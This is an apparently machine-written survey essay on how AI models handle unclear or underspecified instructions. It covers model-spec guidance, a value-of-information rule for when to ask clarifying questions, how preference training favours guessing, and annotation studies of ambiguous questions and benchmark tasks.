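# Unclear instructions to AI models: better datasets or better disambiguation by the model

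## What makes an instruction unclear, and where it can be dealt with

People direct AI models in ordinary language, which leaves much unspecified. A programmer might tell a coding assistant, "delete the old branch". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, the shared store that holds a team's program and its history. Three branches might fit this description: one named "login-old", one that nobody has touched for fourteen months, and one that a colleague replaced last week with a rewritten version. The programmer means one of them, but the instruction doesn't specify which, and if the assistant picks the wrong one it may destroy work that exists nowhere else.

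Developers can deal with unclear instructions by changing the material on which they train and test a model, for instance by writing fuller instructions or adding examples in which the model should ask for clarification. They can also leave instructions as people write them and have the model work out what each one means when it receives it. The second approach depends on the first, because a model learns when to ask largely from its training.

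### Ambiguity, missing information and their neighbours

A *reading* is one of the things an instruction could reasonably mean. An instruction is *ambiguous* when its wording supports two or more readings that call for different results. "The old branch" is ambiguous because each reading would lead to deleting a different branch. If all three descriptions fit the same branch, "old" would still have several senses, but the instruction would not be ambiguous, because the same branch would be deleted under every reading.

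An instruction is *underspecified* when it leaves out information needed to do what the user wants. Even if the repository had only one old branch, the programmer would not have said whether to delete just the copy on their own machine or also the one on the team's server. An "unclear instruction" is one with either fault or both.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for turning complete tasks into incomplete ones, distinguishes ambiguity from underspecification more sharply. It calls a request ambiguous if each interpretation leads to a different answer that could be complete in itself, and underspecified if it lacks critical information without which nobody can carry it out. This distinction works well for building a test, but the two faults are hard to separate in everyday requests. The programmer's request could equally be described as using a phrase with three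 readings or as leaving out the branch's name. The difference matters mostly for the remedy. A model that has found the possible readings can list them and let the user choose, whereas a model that hasn't been given a budget or a deadline may have to ask an open question.

An instruction can also be vague, meaning that it uses a word with no sharp boundary. A branch untouched for two years is old and one changed yesterday is not, but no particular day separates old branches from the rest. Often this does no harm. Someone who wants "a short summary" will accept eighty words or a hundred and twenty, and would find a question about the length annoying. But when the result depends on where the boundary is, a vague instruction is missing information. If the instruction is to delete every old branch, for example, the cut-off date may determine whether eleven branches are deleted or forty.

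Instructions can conflict even when each one is clear. OpenAI (2025) gives an example in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The developer of a tutoring product has told the model to give hints and never the full solution, but a pupil tells it to ignore that and solve the problem. Asking the pupil what they meant would not resolve the conflict. OpenAI resolves it by ranking a developer's instructions above a user's, so the model keeps giving hints. Some contradictions do come from a slip, such as a forgotten "not", and in those cases OpenAI wanted the model to lean towards checking with the user before any action with serious consequences.

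Whether an instruction is underspecified depends on what its author wanted, and the words alone may not show it. Pu and colleagues ran into this when they deleted pieces from *fully specified instructions*, which supply every goal, input, constraint and piece of context that the scoring depends on. If one takes the age range out of a request for all users aged 18 to 34, the remainder is a request for all users. It is clear and feasible, and it is a different task. To catch such cases the researchers ran a model several times on each shortened instruction and compared where the runs ended. They used four classes:

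- A gap is *outcome-critical* if no run succeeds without the missing information.
- It is *divergent* if some runs succeed and the runs end in different states.
- It is *benign* if the runs all reach the same successful end, so that the model has evidently inferred what was missing.
- The shortened instruction is a *new task* if every run fails by the original standard but all arrive at the same, legitimate result.

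Among 233 shortened versions of office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign and 18 were new tasks. The researchers targeted important details for deletion, so these proportions don't show how often ordinary omissions matter. They still show that a model doesn't always need to ask when information is missing.

### Four kinds of gap

Pu and colleagues also sorted missing information by type. They reviewed failures on 33 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a test in which models work as staff of a simulated software firm, and noted which missing information made the models fail or diverge.

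| Kind of gap | What is missing | Everyday case | What the user left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The thing to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary." | For whom, and how long |
| Constraint | Limits, thresholds or methods | "Book a reasonable flight." | The budget |
| Input | The file, data source or system to use | "Use the latest dataset." | Which dataset, and where it is |
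| Context | Background that the user takes for granted | "Send the report to the team." | Which team, and by email or chat |

The type of gap gives some hint of where to find the missing information. A model with access to the files can often find the latest dataset by searching them, but it can't find out how much the traveller is willing to pay this way unless the traveller has booked before and the model has access to the records.

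The categories can overlap. The researchers place unclear references under context, which would make "the old branch" a context gap, but the branch could also be called an input because it is the resource the model has to work on. The scheme also comes from workplace tasks, while someone asking for medical or legal advice is more likely to leave out facts about themselves than the location of a file.

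### What a model can do about it

The assistant in the repository could pick one branch, delete it and report that the job is done. This is a *silent assumption*, in which the assistant chooses one reading of the instruction and acts on it without telling the user. It is the fastest course if the guess is right, and nobody notices, but the programmer may not discover a wrong guess until weeks later.

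The assistant could make the same choice and tell the user, "I took 'old' to mean the branch with no changes for fourteen months." This lets the user object, but before a deletion the assistant has to state its assumption first or make sure the deletion can be undone. The assistant could instead ask a *clarifying question*, a request for information that would show which reading the user meant or fill the gap.

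Covering several readings at once suits answers better than actions. A model asked "What is the capital of Georgia?" can give both Tbilisi and Atlanta in one sentence, but it would be absurd to delete all three branches because it is unclear which one the user meant. Looking up the missing fact often works in a repository, which records when each branch last changed and whether its contents are already part of the main program. If two candidates remain after the search, the assistant can at least ask a more specific question. It can also stop, explain why and leave everything as it was, which avoids any loss but leaves the task undone.

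In practice, good responses combine guessing with checking. In one example from the 2025 Model Spec, a user wants to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional email. OpenAI's recommended reply offers to show the list of newsletters before unsubscribing and to archive the promotional messages instead of deleting them, so that a wrong guess does little harm. In another example, about a business trip to London, the model sends a single message in place of half a dozen questions. It sets out what it is about to book, says it will assume non-stop flights, gives a ceiling of $4,000 and asks for corrections.

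Pu and colleagues note that asking a question interrupts the user, delays the work, and reduces trust in a system that keeps asking. *Over-asking* means asking when the model could have inferred the answer, or when the answer would not change the result enough to justify the interruption. OpenAI's 2025 text adds a subtler problem: users who have to confirm every trivial step may start approving everything out of habit, so that confirmation no longer protects them when a step matters. The usual measure of whether a question is worth asking is the *value of information*, the expected improvement in the outcome from learning a fact before acting.

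### Training, and the two routes

A chat model starts as a network trained to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Developers then train it to follow instructions, using three main methods. In imitation, the model learns to reproduce example responses written by people or other models. In training on *preference data*, which are pairs of responses with the better one labelled, the model moves towards the kind of response the labellers favoured. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

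Any of these can teach a model how to treat unclear instructions, even when nobody intends it. If every example response answers straight away, the model gets no examples of asking for clarification. Labellers choosing between a finished answer and a question may well choose the answer, particularly if they never see how the conversation would have continued. And when the score comes from running tests on finished code, with no user there to reply, asking a question adds nothing to the score.

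A *data-side measure* is a change to the instructions, examples or labels that developers use to train or test a model. In the branch example, developers could rewrite the instruction to name the branch, keep the wording but label three readings as acceptable instead of one, or add an example in which the assistant asks which branch the user means. *Model-side disambiguation* is anything the model and the software around it do to settle or handle the meaning of an unclear instruction when they receive it.

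The two routes overlap, and no definition will fully separate them. Teaching a model to ask questions takes training data, because somebody has to write the example questions, label the pairs or design the score that rewards a good question. An experiment that improves a model's questions by training it on better examples therefore belongs to both routes. The routes still differ in when the work happens and what is known at that moment. Annotators settle meanings in advance for users they will never meet, while a model that settles the meaning when the instruction arrives may be able to consult the actual user and repository.

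OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges a limit to each route. Training can never cover every behaviour, it says, because real use brings a long tail of situations that appear only at scale. A model, for its part, can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and it rarely knows the user's full circumstances. OpenAI's partial answer to both problems is the *default*, a "best guess" about what to do when neither the user nor the developer has specified a preference. Defaults work well enough for tone and length, but they cannot determine which branch to choose.

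### Agents, harnesses and simulated users

An *agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, such as those for opening files, running programs and sending messages. The *harness* is the software around the agent that supplies its context and tools and runs its actions. The model's apparent judgement about when to ask for clarification depends in large part on the harness. If the harness gives the agent no way to reach the user, the agent cannot get an answer before it acts. It also cannot look up which branch is stale if the harness doesn't provide the repository's history.

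Testing agents with real people on call is slow and expensive, so researchers commonly use a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the user and answers the agent's questions. Pu and colleagues give the agent a tool for asking the simulated user questions. The simulated user has the complete original task and the pieces that the researchers removed. It answers questions about those pieces and tells the agent to use its best judgement for anything else. The researchers can then record the *ask rate*, the share of runs in which the agent asks at least one clarifying question, and compare success with and without the tool.

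Such a simulated user knows exactly what is missing and never loses patience. The same researchers note that real users may not know which details the task needs, so a gain from asking a simulated user is probably nearer the upper end of what a question can achieve.

### What developers want from their models

*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI developers around the world have begun to publish model specs, its term for any document in which a developer describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's first model spec, from 2024, listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among its default behaviours (OpenAI, *Introducing the Model Spec*).

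In the October 2025 version, OpenAI went further. When the model cannot tell what the user wants, it was to give "a robust answer or a safe guess" where possible, state its assumptions, and ask the user questions "as appropriate". A robust answer is presumably one that holds up under several readings, and a safe guess one that does little damage if it is wrong. OpenAI wanted agents to be more cautious, to limit the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause. But it also wrote that models should generally assume a user has the goals and preferences of an average, reasonable person, and should avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions". Under this guidance, a model asked for a poem about autumn should write one without asking questions first, but it should ask about the branch unless the repository's records settle the matter.

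OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models that take more consequential actions have to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. On that account, a model given an ambiguous request should cover the different readings if possible, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. OpenAI also describes a tension that the older wording left mostly implicit. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases its users did not foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for theirs.

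The new text has a section on memories and earlier conversations, which models use to fill many gaps. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German trade site, OpenAI wants models to disclose an assumption or ask, rather than decide silently, when the matter is unclear or sensitive, or the action is expensive. A preference that the model has inferred from context may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. One change weakens a safeguard, at least on paper. Mowshowitz notes that users can now explicitly set aside OpenAI's principle on controlling side effects, which nobody could override before.

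Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request and ask when the ambiguity is genuine. The constitution states no general preference for asking over assuming. On longer autonomous tasks, stopping for a person's input can take a lot of time, and Claude should avoid that delay when it reasonably can. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI's document sets out rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasizes character and virtue.

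These are statements of aim, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. It had made the same admission about the October 2025 version. The wording also leaves the hardest decision to whoever writes the training examples, who must decide what "as appropriate" and "trivial" mean in a given case. Published examples could help, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. That complaint seems to apply to an example KIberblick describes, in which an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user when the bank details have changed. Almost any careful clerk would check too, because changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud. In a harder example, an agent asked to delete a branch would be fairly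 sure which one the programmer means, could restore it for a week after deletion, and would have been told not to interrupt.

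## Theory: why people leave things out, and when a question is worth asking

### Short messages and shared context

A programmer who types "delete the old branch" without naming the branch is using language in the ordinary way. In 1949 the linguist George Kingsley Zipf argued that ambiguity arises because speakers and listeners both want to save effort. A speaker would do the least work in a language with one short word for everything, and a listener would do the least work if every meaning had its own word. Zipf thought that languages settle somewhere between the two. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, also trace ambiguity to rational communication but describe the trade-off differently. They argue that a one-word language would not suit even the speaker, who would have to spend effort clearing up the confusion. In their account,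 every language has to balance clarity (the chance that the listener recovers the intended meaning) against ease.

Their first argument uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If P(m) is the probability that the speaker intends meaning m, the entropy is H[M] = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m). Three equally likely branches give about 1.58 bits. Now suppose the listener knows that the team spent the morning replacing its login page, which makes "login-old" 90% likely and leaves 5% for each of the others. The uncertainty falls to about 0.57 bits. Context does not reduce uncertainty on every single occasion, but if it carries any information about meaning, it does so on average:

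H[M] > H[M | C]

Here C is the context, including what both sides know about the world. An efficient message supplies only the information that the context doesn't provide. A reader without the context faces the larger uncertainty, so the same message looks ambiguous to them.

The second argument is that ambiguity lets a language reuse its easier words. If two meanings seldom turn up in the same contexts, both can share the easier word, which saves speakers effort on one meaning without adding any on the other. "Run" can mean a score in baseball or a tear in tights because the conversation usually makes clear which is meant. Piantadosi and colleagues tested the prediction that easier words have more meanings in English, German and Dutch, and found that shorter and more frequent words did have more. The evidence was less consistent for words with common sound patterns, and among German syllables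 the effect of length was the opposite of the one predicted. The three languages are also closely related. *The role of pragmatic mechanisms in referential communication and categorization* gives some independent support with a computer simulation, in which artificial agents that could take context into account developed shorter and more ambiguous messages without performing any worse.

Both arguments hold only if the speaker and the listener share much the same picture of the world and are about equally good at using context. A model that receives one line of text doesn't meet that condition, so the same four words can be unclear to it but efficient for a colleague who spent the morning on the login page.

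In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice described how listeners infer what a speaker leaves unsaid. He started from the idea that people treat conversation as cooperative and expect contributions to be relevant, truthful, clear and as informative as the purpose requires. A person helping to mend a car who hears that the other needs four screws should hand over four, "rather than two or six". When a stranded driver says that the car is out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner, the driver can infer that the garage is probably open, since the remark would otherwise be pointless. Grice wrote that a hearer works this out from the words, the cooperative principle, the context and background knowledge, and also by assuming that both people have all of this available and know that they do. That assumption is doubtful between a person and a model. For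 example, the user may assume that the model remembers last week's conversation when it has no record of it.

Grice also told speakers to avoid ambiguity, but Wasow, in *Ambiguity Avoidance is Overrated*, reviews evidence that they mostly don't. In one set of experiments by Victor Ferreira and colleagues, people described a picture to a partner. When the display showed both a flying bat and a baseball bat, speakers added a distinguishing word only about 60% of the time. When it showed two flying bats of different sizes, they did so 99% of the time. People seem to notice two similar things in front of them much more reliably than they notice that a word has two meanings. A programmer looking at a list of three branches would probably name the branch they mean, but a programmer with only that branch in mind may not notice that "old" also fits the others.

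Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with finding out what a system should do, takes a harsher view of the customer. According to the Interaction Design Foundation's *Requirements Engineering*, projects often begin with a vague statement of intent, and clients often don't know exactly what they want until repeated discussion makes the boundaries clearer. Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh (2011) use the term "unknown knowns" for knowledge that customers have but do not pass on. Some customers withhold it for advantage, some don't realise it matters, some try to explain it and can't, and some don't know they have it. A user who asks for "a report on sales" may realise that they strongly prefer weekly figures only when they see monthly ones.

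### What this means for the data

Developers cannot remove every ambiguity from their data, and trying to would be mostly useless. Wasow cites a parsing program that found 455 grammatical structures in a request to list the sales of certain products from 1973 and 1972. Human readers hardly notice the ambiguity, and rewording the request to allow only the intended structure would make it longer and probably harder to read.

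Fuller wording does help when context doesn't make the meaning clear. Pilots say "Bravo" instead of "B" because short letter names are easy to confuse over a noisy radio, and it is similarly sensible to spell out an instruction when a mistake would have serious consequences. But completing every instruction in the training data has two drawbacks. A model trained only on complete instructions would get little practice with the incomplete ones people write. Whoever completes an instruction also needs a source for the missing facts. If the original user never decided between weekly and monthly figures, an annotator who adds "weekly" has made up a preference.

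The communicative argument also suggests another way to improve datasets, which is to store each instruction with its context. If a dataset keeps "delete the old branch" but discards the earlier conversation that established which branch was meant, a clear request becomes unclear. Training a model to ask for clarification on such examples would teach it to ask even when the context contains the answer.

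### When asking is better than guessing

Since unclear instructions will keep arriving, the model needs some rule for when to interrupt. Suppose its best guess is right with probability *p*. A right result brings a benefit *B*, a wrong one does damage *L*, and a question costs *c* in delay and annoyance, all measured on one scale. If the reply always settles the matter, asking gives *B* − *c*. Guessing gives, on average, *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*. Asking is better when the first exceeds the second, which simplifies to:

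(1 − *p*)(*B* + *L*) > *c*

The left side is the value of information. It is the chance of a wrong guess multiplied by the loss from that guess, which is the benefit the user misses plus the damage done.

Suppose an assistant is 95% sure which branch the programmer means, with *B* = 10 and *c* = 1. If the team can restore a deleted branch in a minute, *L* might be 2. The left side is then 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, which is less than *c*, so the assistant should go ahead. If the branch holds the only copy of someone's work, *L* might be 40. The left side is then 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, so the assistant should ask, even though it is just as confident as before. With these numbers, it should ask below about 92% confidence when the branch is easy to restore and below 98% when it holds the only copy, so no single confidence threshold suits every task. The controlled tests address whether agents do adjust to the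 stakes.

Some ways of avoiding a question change one of these quantities. Searching the repository's history raises *p*, archiving a branch instead of deleting it lowers *L*, and putting several doubts into one message reduces the effort of resolving each.

A model can answer several readings of a request at once, so that the user reads a longer reply instead of answering a question. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) recommends this because it saves a round of conversation, and pairs each answer with its reading so that the user can find the right one. The paper limits the readings to five and suggests that clarifying questions may suit requests with more. The method works best when the output is text or a database query that nobody has run yet.

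The inequality is only as accurate as its inputs, and it omits a good deal, including the chance that a reply doesn't help. If a reply settles the matter with probability *r*, and otherwise leaves the model no better informed, the value of asking falls to *r*(1 − *p*)(*B* + *L*). In the expensive case above, asking stops being worthwhile when fewer than 40% of replies settle the matter.

The model also has to estimate *p*. If it is 99% sure when it should be 95% sure, it computes an expected loss of 0.5 instead of 2.5 in the case where a mistake is more serious, and deletes the branch without asking. It also can't assign a probability to a reading it hasn't thought of. If the programmer meant an old branch in a different repository, a question offering three names from this one may only confuse them, though an open question could still reveal the error.

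For a question to be worth asking, the model must also be able to do the task once it understands it. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2023) separate uncertainty about what the user means from uncertainty caused by the model's ignorance. "Who wins at the end of Friday Night Lights?" could refer to the book, the film or the television series. Asking which one the user means is useful if the model knows how each of them ends, but not if it knows none of the endings. They therefore want a system to estimate how much clarification would improve its answer, which a simple measure of confidence does not show. In their tests, a system may ask about a fixed share of requests, say 10%, and has to choose the ones where it expects clarification to help most, so they don't have to quantify the burden of interrupting the user.

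### Machines that are uncertain about the goal

The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues have built the same reasoning into a more general model, the *assistance game*. Its two players, a person and a machine, receive the same payoff, which depends on how well the outcome fits the person's goal. Only the person knows that goal. The machine starts by assigning a probability to each possible goal, then revises these probabilities based on what the person says and does.

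Suppose the machine gives the three branches probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with *B* = 10, *L* = 40 and *c* = 1 as before. Deleting the most likely branch has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 40 = −10. Deleting nothing gives 0, and asking gives 10 − 1 = 9 if the programmer replies clearly. Asking maximizes the machine's own expected payoff, so it asks without needing a separate rule to be careful. In general, truthful information can never lower the expected payoff in such a game if getting it subtracts nothing, because the machine can still do whatever it would have done without it. Asking can therefore be a mistake only because of the amount *c* that the question itself subtracts.

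The machine's incentive to ask depends on its uncertainty about the goal and on sharing the programmer's payoff. If designers program it to take "old" as "longest untouched", it is certain of its goal, and a question would lower its payoff by 1 with no benefit. If they reward it for the number of branches it deletes, the programmer's intention doesn't affect its payoff.

An assistance game also gives the person a reason to be brief. Suppose writing out every detail takes the user 3 units of effort, while a short instruction leads to a question one time in five, and each question takes 1 unit. Short instructions then take 0.2 units on average. This is the communicative argument with the possibility of a reply added, and it works only if the machine asks at the right times.

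The account's weakest assumption is that the person knows the goal, which is also where requirements engineering finds the trouble. A user who hasn't decided what the report should contain can't reveal a preference by answering a question about it. A rough draft may then help more than a question, because it gives the user something to react to. The account also requires the machine's initial list of possible goals to include the real one, which the machine may not have considered, just as it may not have considered the intended reading of an instruction.

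### Why rewarding the next response teaches guessing

Chat models do not come out of training as players of an assistance game. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, a paper by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Maryland, argue that the usual training on preference data pushes models the other way. They model a conversation as a decision process with a hidden goal, θ. The user expresses θ in a query *q*, which may leave part of it out, and the chatbot and the user then take turns. The best chatbot is the one that maximises the expected usefulness *U* of the whole conversation:

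E[ *U*(θ, whole conversation) ]

Training on labellers' judgements of single responses maximises something else, where *a* is one response and the goals and queries are those that labellers deal with:

E_labellers[ *U*(θ, *q*, *a*) ]

The two expressions differ in how much of the conversation they count. In the example of the branch that exists in one copy, with the model 95% sure, asking is worth 9 over the whole conversation and guessing is worth 7.5. On the first response alone, guessing is still worth 7.5, but asking is worth −1, because the question has put the user to some trouble and delivered nothing yet. Training that rewards only the first response will favour guessing, even when asking would be better for everyone.

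A labeller does not know what the original user wanted and has to judge responses by their own interpretation of the request. Herlihy and colleagues cite earlier work in which labellers preferred longer, more detailed responses than users do, perhaps because a long response covers more of what the user might have wanted and the labeller doesn't have to use it.

The researchers present this explanation as a conjecture, and their experiments test its consequences more than its truth. They worked with GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, and could not alter its training. They first used GPT-4 to classify 600 English queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, and it marked more than 23% as lacking something important. That figure is rough, because the same classifier caught only 14% of the critically underspecified queries in an artificial set whose gaps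 the researchers had made themselves. The definition may explain some of the misses. It counted a request for a film as critically underspecified if it gave no more than one of four requirements, but many people would recommend a film to someone who asked only for "a comedy".

GPT-4 mostly answered directly, no matter how much information was missing. To test whether this led to worse answers, Herlihy and colleagues built a two-step recommendation task. A simulated user wanted a film that met requirements for genre, release date, audience and running time, but mentioned only some of them. If the chatbot asked a question, the user revealed only the requirements that the question covered. The score was the share of the four requirements that the recommended films met.

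Responses that began with a few questions scored zero at the first step but overtook direct answers at the second, most clearly when the first request contained very little information. Hedged replies, which listed options for different circumstances, scored lower than direct answers because many of the options were irrelevant to the user. The questions were shorter than the other responses, and direct answers to critically underspecified requests were the longest of all, padded with explanations and extra titles.

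The researchers then tried two interventions that left the model itself unchanged. One was a fixed system message, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Telling GPT-4 to consider whether it had enough information made little difference. A more explicit version told it to ask about the most relevant missing factors and otherwise to answer directly. This raised scores when requests gave very little information and left behaviour close to normal when they were complete. But GPT-4 also asked too many questions, tending to ask more than three when a request was critically underspecified. The score ignored the user's effort in answering them, so the improvement reflects only the benefit side of the inequality and leaves out *c*.

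The other intervention used past conversations to choose a strategy. For each earlier query, it estimated how well the conversation would turn out if the chatbot began by answering, hedging or asking. For a new query, it found the five most similar earlier ones, averaged their results for each strategy, and gave GPT-4 the system message for the strategy with the best average. This did slightly better than the fixed message, and again the gain over GPT-4's default behaviour was largest when queries left out the most information. Herlihy and colleagues caution that the fixed message could do better if the past conversations are unlike the new ones. Their test also had more complete data than a company's logs would provide, because they could generate the outcome of every strategy for every earlier query, whereas a log records only what happened after the response the chatbot gave.

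The second method uses data to choose how the model responds, so it belongs to both routes. Both results rely on simulated users who always answer and always tell the truth. The researchers say real users will vary in patience, and for some, a better recommendation may not be worth the trouble of answering.

### What the arguments leave open

The two causes that Herlihy and colleagues propose need different fixes. If the problem is that labellers judge one turn at a time, developers need to show them, or simulate, what happens after the question, as some later work on labelling does. If the problem is that labellers' preferences differ from users', the same people judging longer conversations would pass on the same bias, and developers would need ratings from the users themselves. The theory doesn't determine which cause matters more. A plain system message was also enough to get GPT-4 to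 ask useful questions, so it already had the ability. To measure how much of its tendency not to ask came from training, researchers would have to change the training and compare the results.

The theory also doesn't supply the numbers in the inequality. The value of *c* in particular depends on circumstances that a model may not be able to detect. A programmer at the keyboard can answer a question about a branch in five seconds, but one who started the agent and went home won't see the question until the next morning, and the work won't have been done overnight.

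## Annotation studies: how much is unclear in collected instructions, and how labels treat it

The more of its instructions are unclear, the more often an assistant has to choose between asking and guessing. Researchers have estimated how many are unclear by having people, and more recently models, read collected questions and requests. The estimates range from under 2% to more than 75%, mostly because the studies count different things.

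### Search questions with several answers

In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) studied 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. The questions came from an existing dataset, and researchers had treated each one as having a single answer. To look for other answers, the team hired workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and kept those who passed a qualification test.

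A worker searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to a question. If there were several, the worker rewrote the question once for each answer, changing as few words as possible to make only that answer correct. "When did Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone movie come out?" became one question about the premiere at a London cinema, on 4 November 2001, and another about the general release twelve days later. For the development and test sets, two workers did this separately, and a third approved, corrected or merged their lists unless they already matched. One worker handled each training question, and nobody checked the result.

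The workers found several answers for 51% of development questions, 56% of test questions and 47% of training questions. Min and colleagues think the training figure is lower because a single worker misses some readings. Their agreement figures, measured in F1 (100 means two lists of answers are identical), support this. Two first-stage workers scored only 60.8 against each other, but when the researchers checked 50 finished lists themselves, they scored 89.0 against the workers. People seem to agree fairly well on whether a proposed reading is valid, but much less on which readings exist before anyone has pointed them out.

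Many of the readings were also not apparent from the question alone, and workers often noticed the second one only after several searches. In a sample of 100, the most common problem was an unclear reference to an event (39%). For example, a television couple's marriage could mean their informal one in one season or their legal one in another. Others were unclear about what to count (27%) or which person or thing a name referred to (23%), as with two American football players called Clay Matthews.

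"Over half" is therefore a high estimate of how often a model should ask. Most people who want the Harry Potter date probably mean the cinema release, and a reply can give both dates in a sentence. Min and colleagues designed their labels for that kind of reply. The correct output lists every reading with its answer, and a model trained on their set would learn to do the same. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) instead supplied a clarifying question for each of 5,653 ambiguous questions, which would teach a model to ask. A model drafted the clarifying questions, and the researchers revised them where necessary.

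Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, extended the count to other question sets with an automatic classifier. They tested ten open models on sorting questions into fully specified and underspecified, and chose the best. It matched existing labels on 71% of 855 questions, and matched labels checked by a linguistically trained author on 77% of 150. Across four benchmarks with 3,824 questions in total, the share it flagged as underspecified ranged from 15.9% in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, to 53.4% in FRAMES, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. These shares are rough, because the classifier is wrong about a quarter of the time. The researchers considered using AmbigQA's labels to build the classifier, but judged that its workers had applied inconsistent thresholds, so they used only examples they had checked by hand.

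Some of the flagged questions have a different fault. One asks who wrote "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride". A model's answer of Wagner counted as wrong because the benchmark's official answer was Mendelssohn. But "Here Comes the Bride" is Wagner's tune, so the question treats two pieces as one and its label is at best half right. In the same study, a model with access to the official answers reworded the flagged questions, and GPT-4o's score on one benchmark, HotpotQA, rose from 34.6% to 51.8%. Huang and colleagues call such gains an upper bound, and part of them may come from the rewording steering models towards doubtful labels.

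### Chat requests and the missing context

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) categorised 3,580 queries from five datasets that developers use to compare chat models. They drew up the categories by reading examples, then had GPT-4o apply them, allowing more than one per query. It labelled 76% of the queries open-ended, 19% subjective and 18% incomplete, but under 2% ambiguous. The last figure is compatible with AmbigQA's because the two studies define ambiguity differently. Malaviya and colleagues used "ambiguous" only for requests such as "What is a transformer?", where a word has several senses, while Min and colleagues, in AmbigQA, counted any question to which Wikipedia supports several answers.

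A broader definition gives a much higher share of unclear requests. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4o to label 500 English queries from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o marked more than 75% as underspecified, meaning they lacked the detail needed for a concrete answer. Herlihy and colleagues reported 23%, but they counted only requests that lacked something important.

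Malaviya and colleagues then tested whether the missing context affects which model appears better. Three models agreed that 1,881 of the queries, just over half, needed more context. For each of these, a model wrote up to ten follow-up questions with possible answers. For example, a request for a five-day itinerary in Switzerland led to a question about budget, with the choices economy, mid-range and luxury. The researchers had 251 people check the results for 154 queries, with three people checking each query. By majority vote, they judged about 76% of the follow-up questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

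The team then compared pairs of models in three conditions. In the first, neither the models nor the judges saw any context. In the second, only the judges saw it, so they rated the same kind of context-free reply against a particular user's needs. In the third, the models also saw it before they replied. For each pair and condition, three people judged each of 100 queries, and five language models judged the full set. The table gives the share of queries on which the majority preferred each model for one pair, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash. The rest were ties.

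| Who saw the context | Human judges: GPT-4o / Gemini | Model judges: GPT-4o / Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% / 49% | 39% / 53% |
| Judges only | 41% / 51% | 54% / 46% |
| Judges and models | 53% / 33% | 68% / 32% |

Both groups of judges switched which model they preferred. The human judges hardly changed their verdict when only they had the context, but they did change it when the models had used the context to write new replies, which suggests that GPT-4o was better at using the details. The model judges switched without any change in what the two models being compared had been given, so context matters most where developers use models as judges. The human percentages are each based on fewer than 100 queries, and Gemini's initial lead of nine points could be chance.

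Context also made judges agree with one another more often, by 3 to 11 percentage points for model judges and 3 to 9 for human judges. Among human judges, the increase was statistically significant for only one of the three pairs of models, and only when the models had the context too.

The same study suggests that silent assumptions suit some users better than others. Gemini-1.5-Pro rated how relevant GPT-4o's context-free replies would be to different kinds of people, and gave higher ratings for users who were Western, on middle to high incomes, and young or middle-aged. On a small sample, human ratings correlated moderately with Gemini's for age (0.65) and culture (0.53) but weakly for income (0.28).

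### Repairing a coding benchmark

Missing details are easier to identify in programming tasks because the tests record exactly what the scoring required. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, gives a model a problem report from an open-source Python project and the project's code. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests and has no user to ask. The tests come from the change that the project's developers eventually made.

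In one report about the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the writer pointed out that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" To pass, a model had to make the function issue a warning that the setting was being phased out, in the exact words the developers settled on in a later discussion, even though the report didn't mention a warning.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers to a task. Each rated how vague the description was and how unfair the tests were, on a scale from 0 to 3, and a 2 or 3 from any one of them was enough to discard the task. The ratings flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Including tasks discarded for other faults, the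 screening removed 68.3% of the sample.

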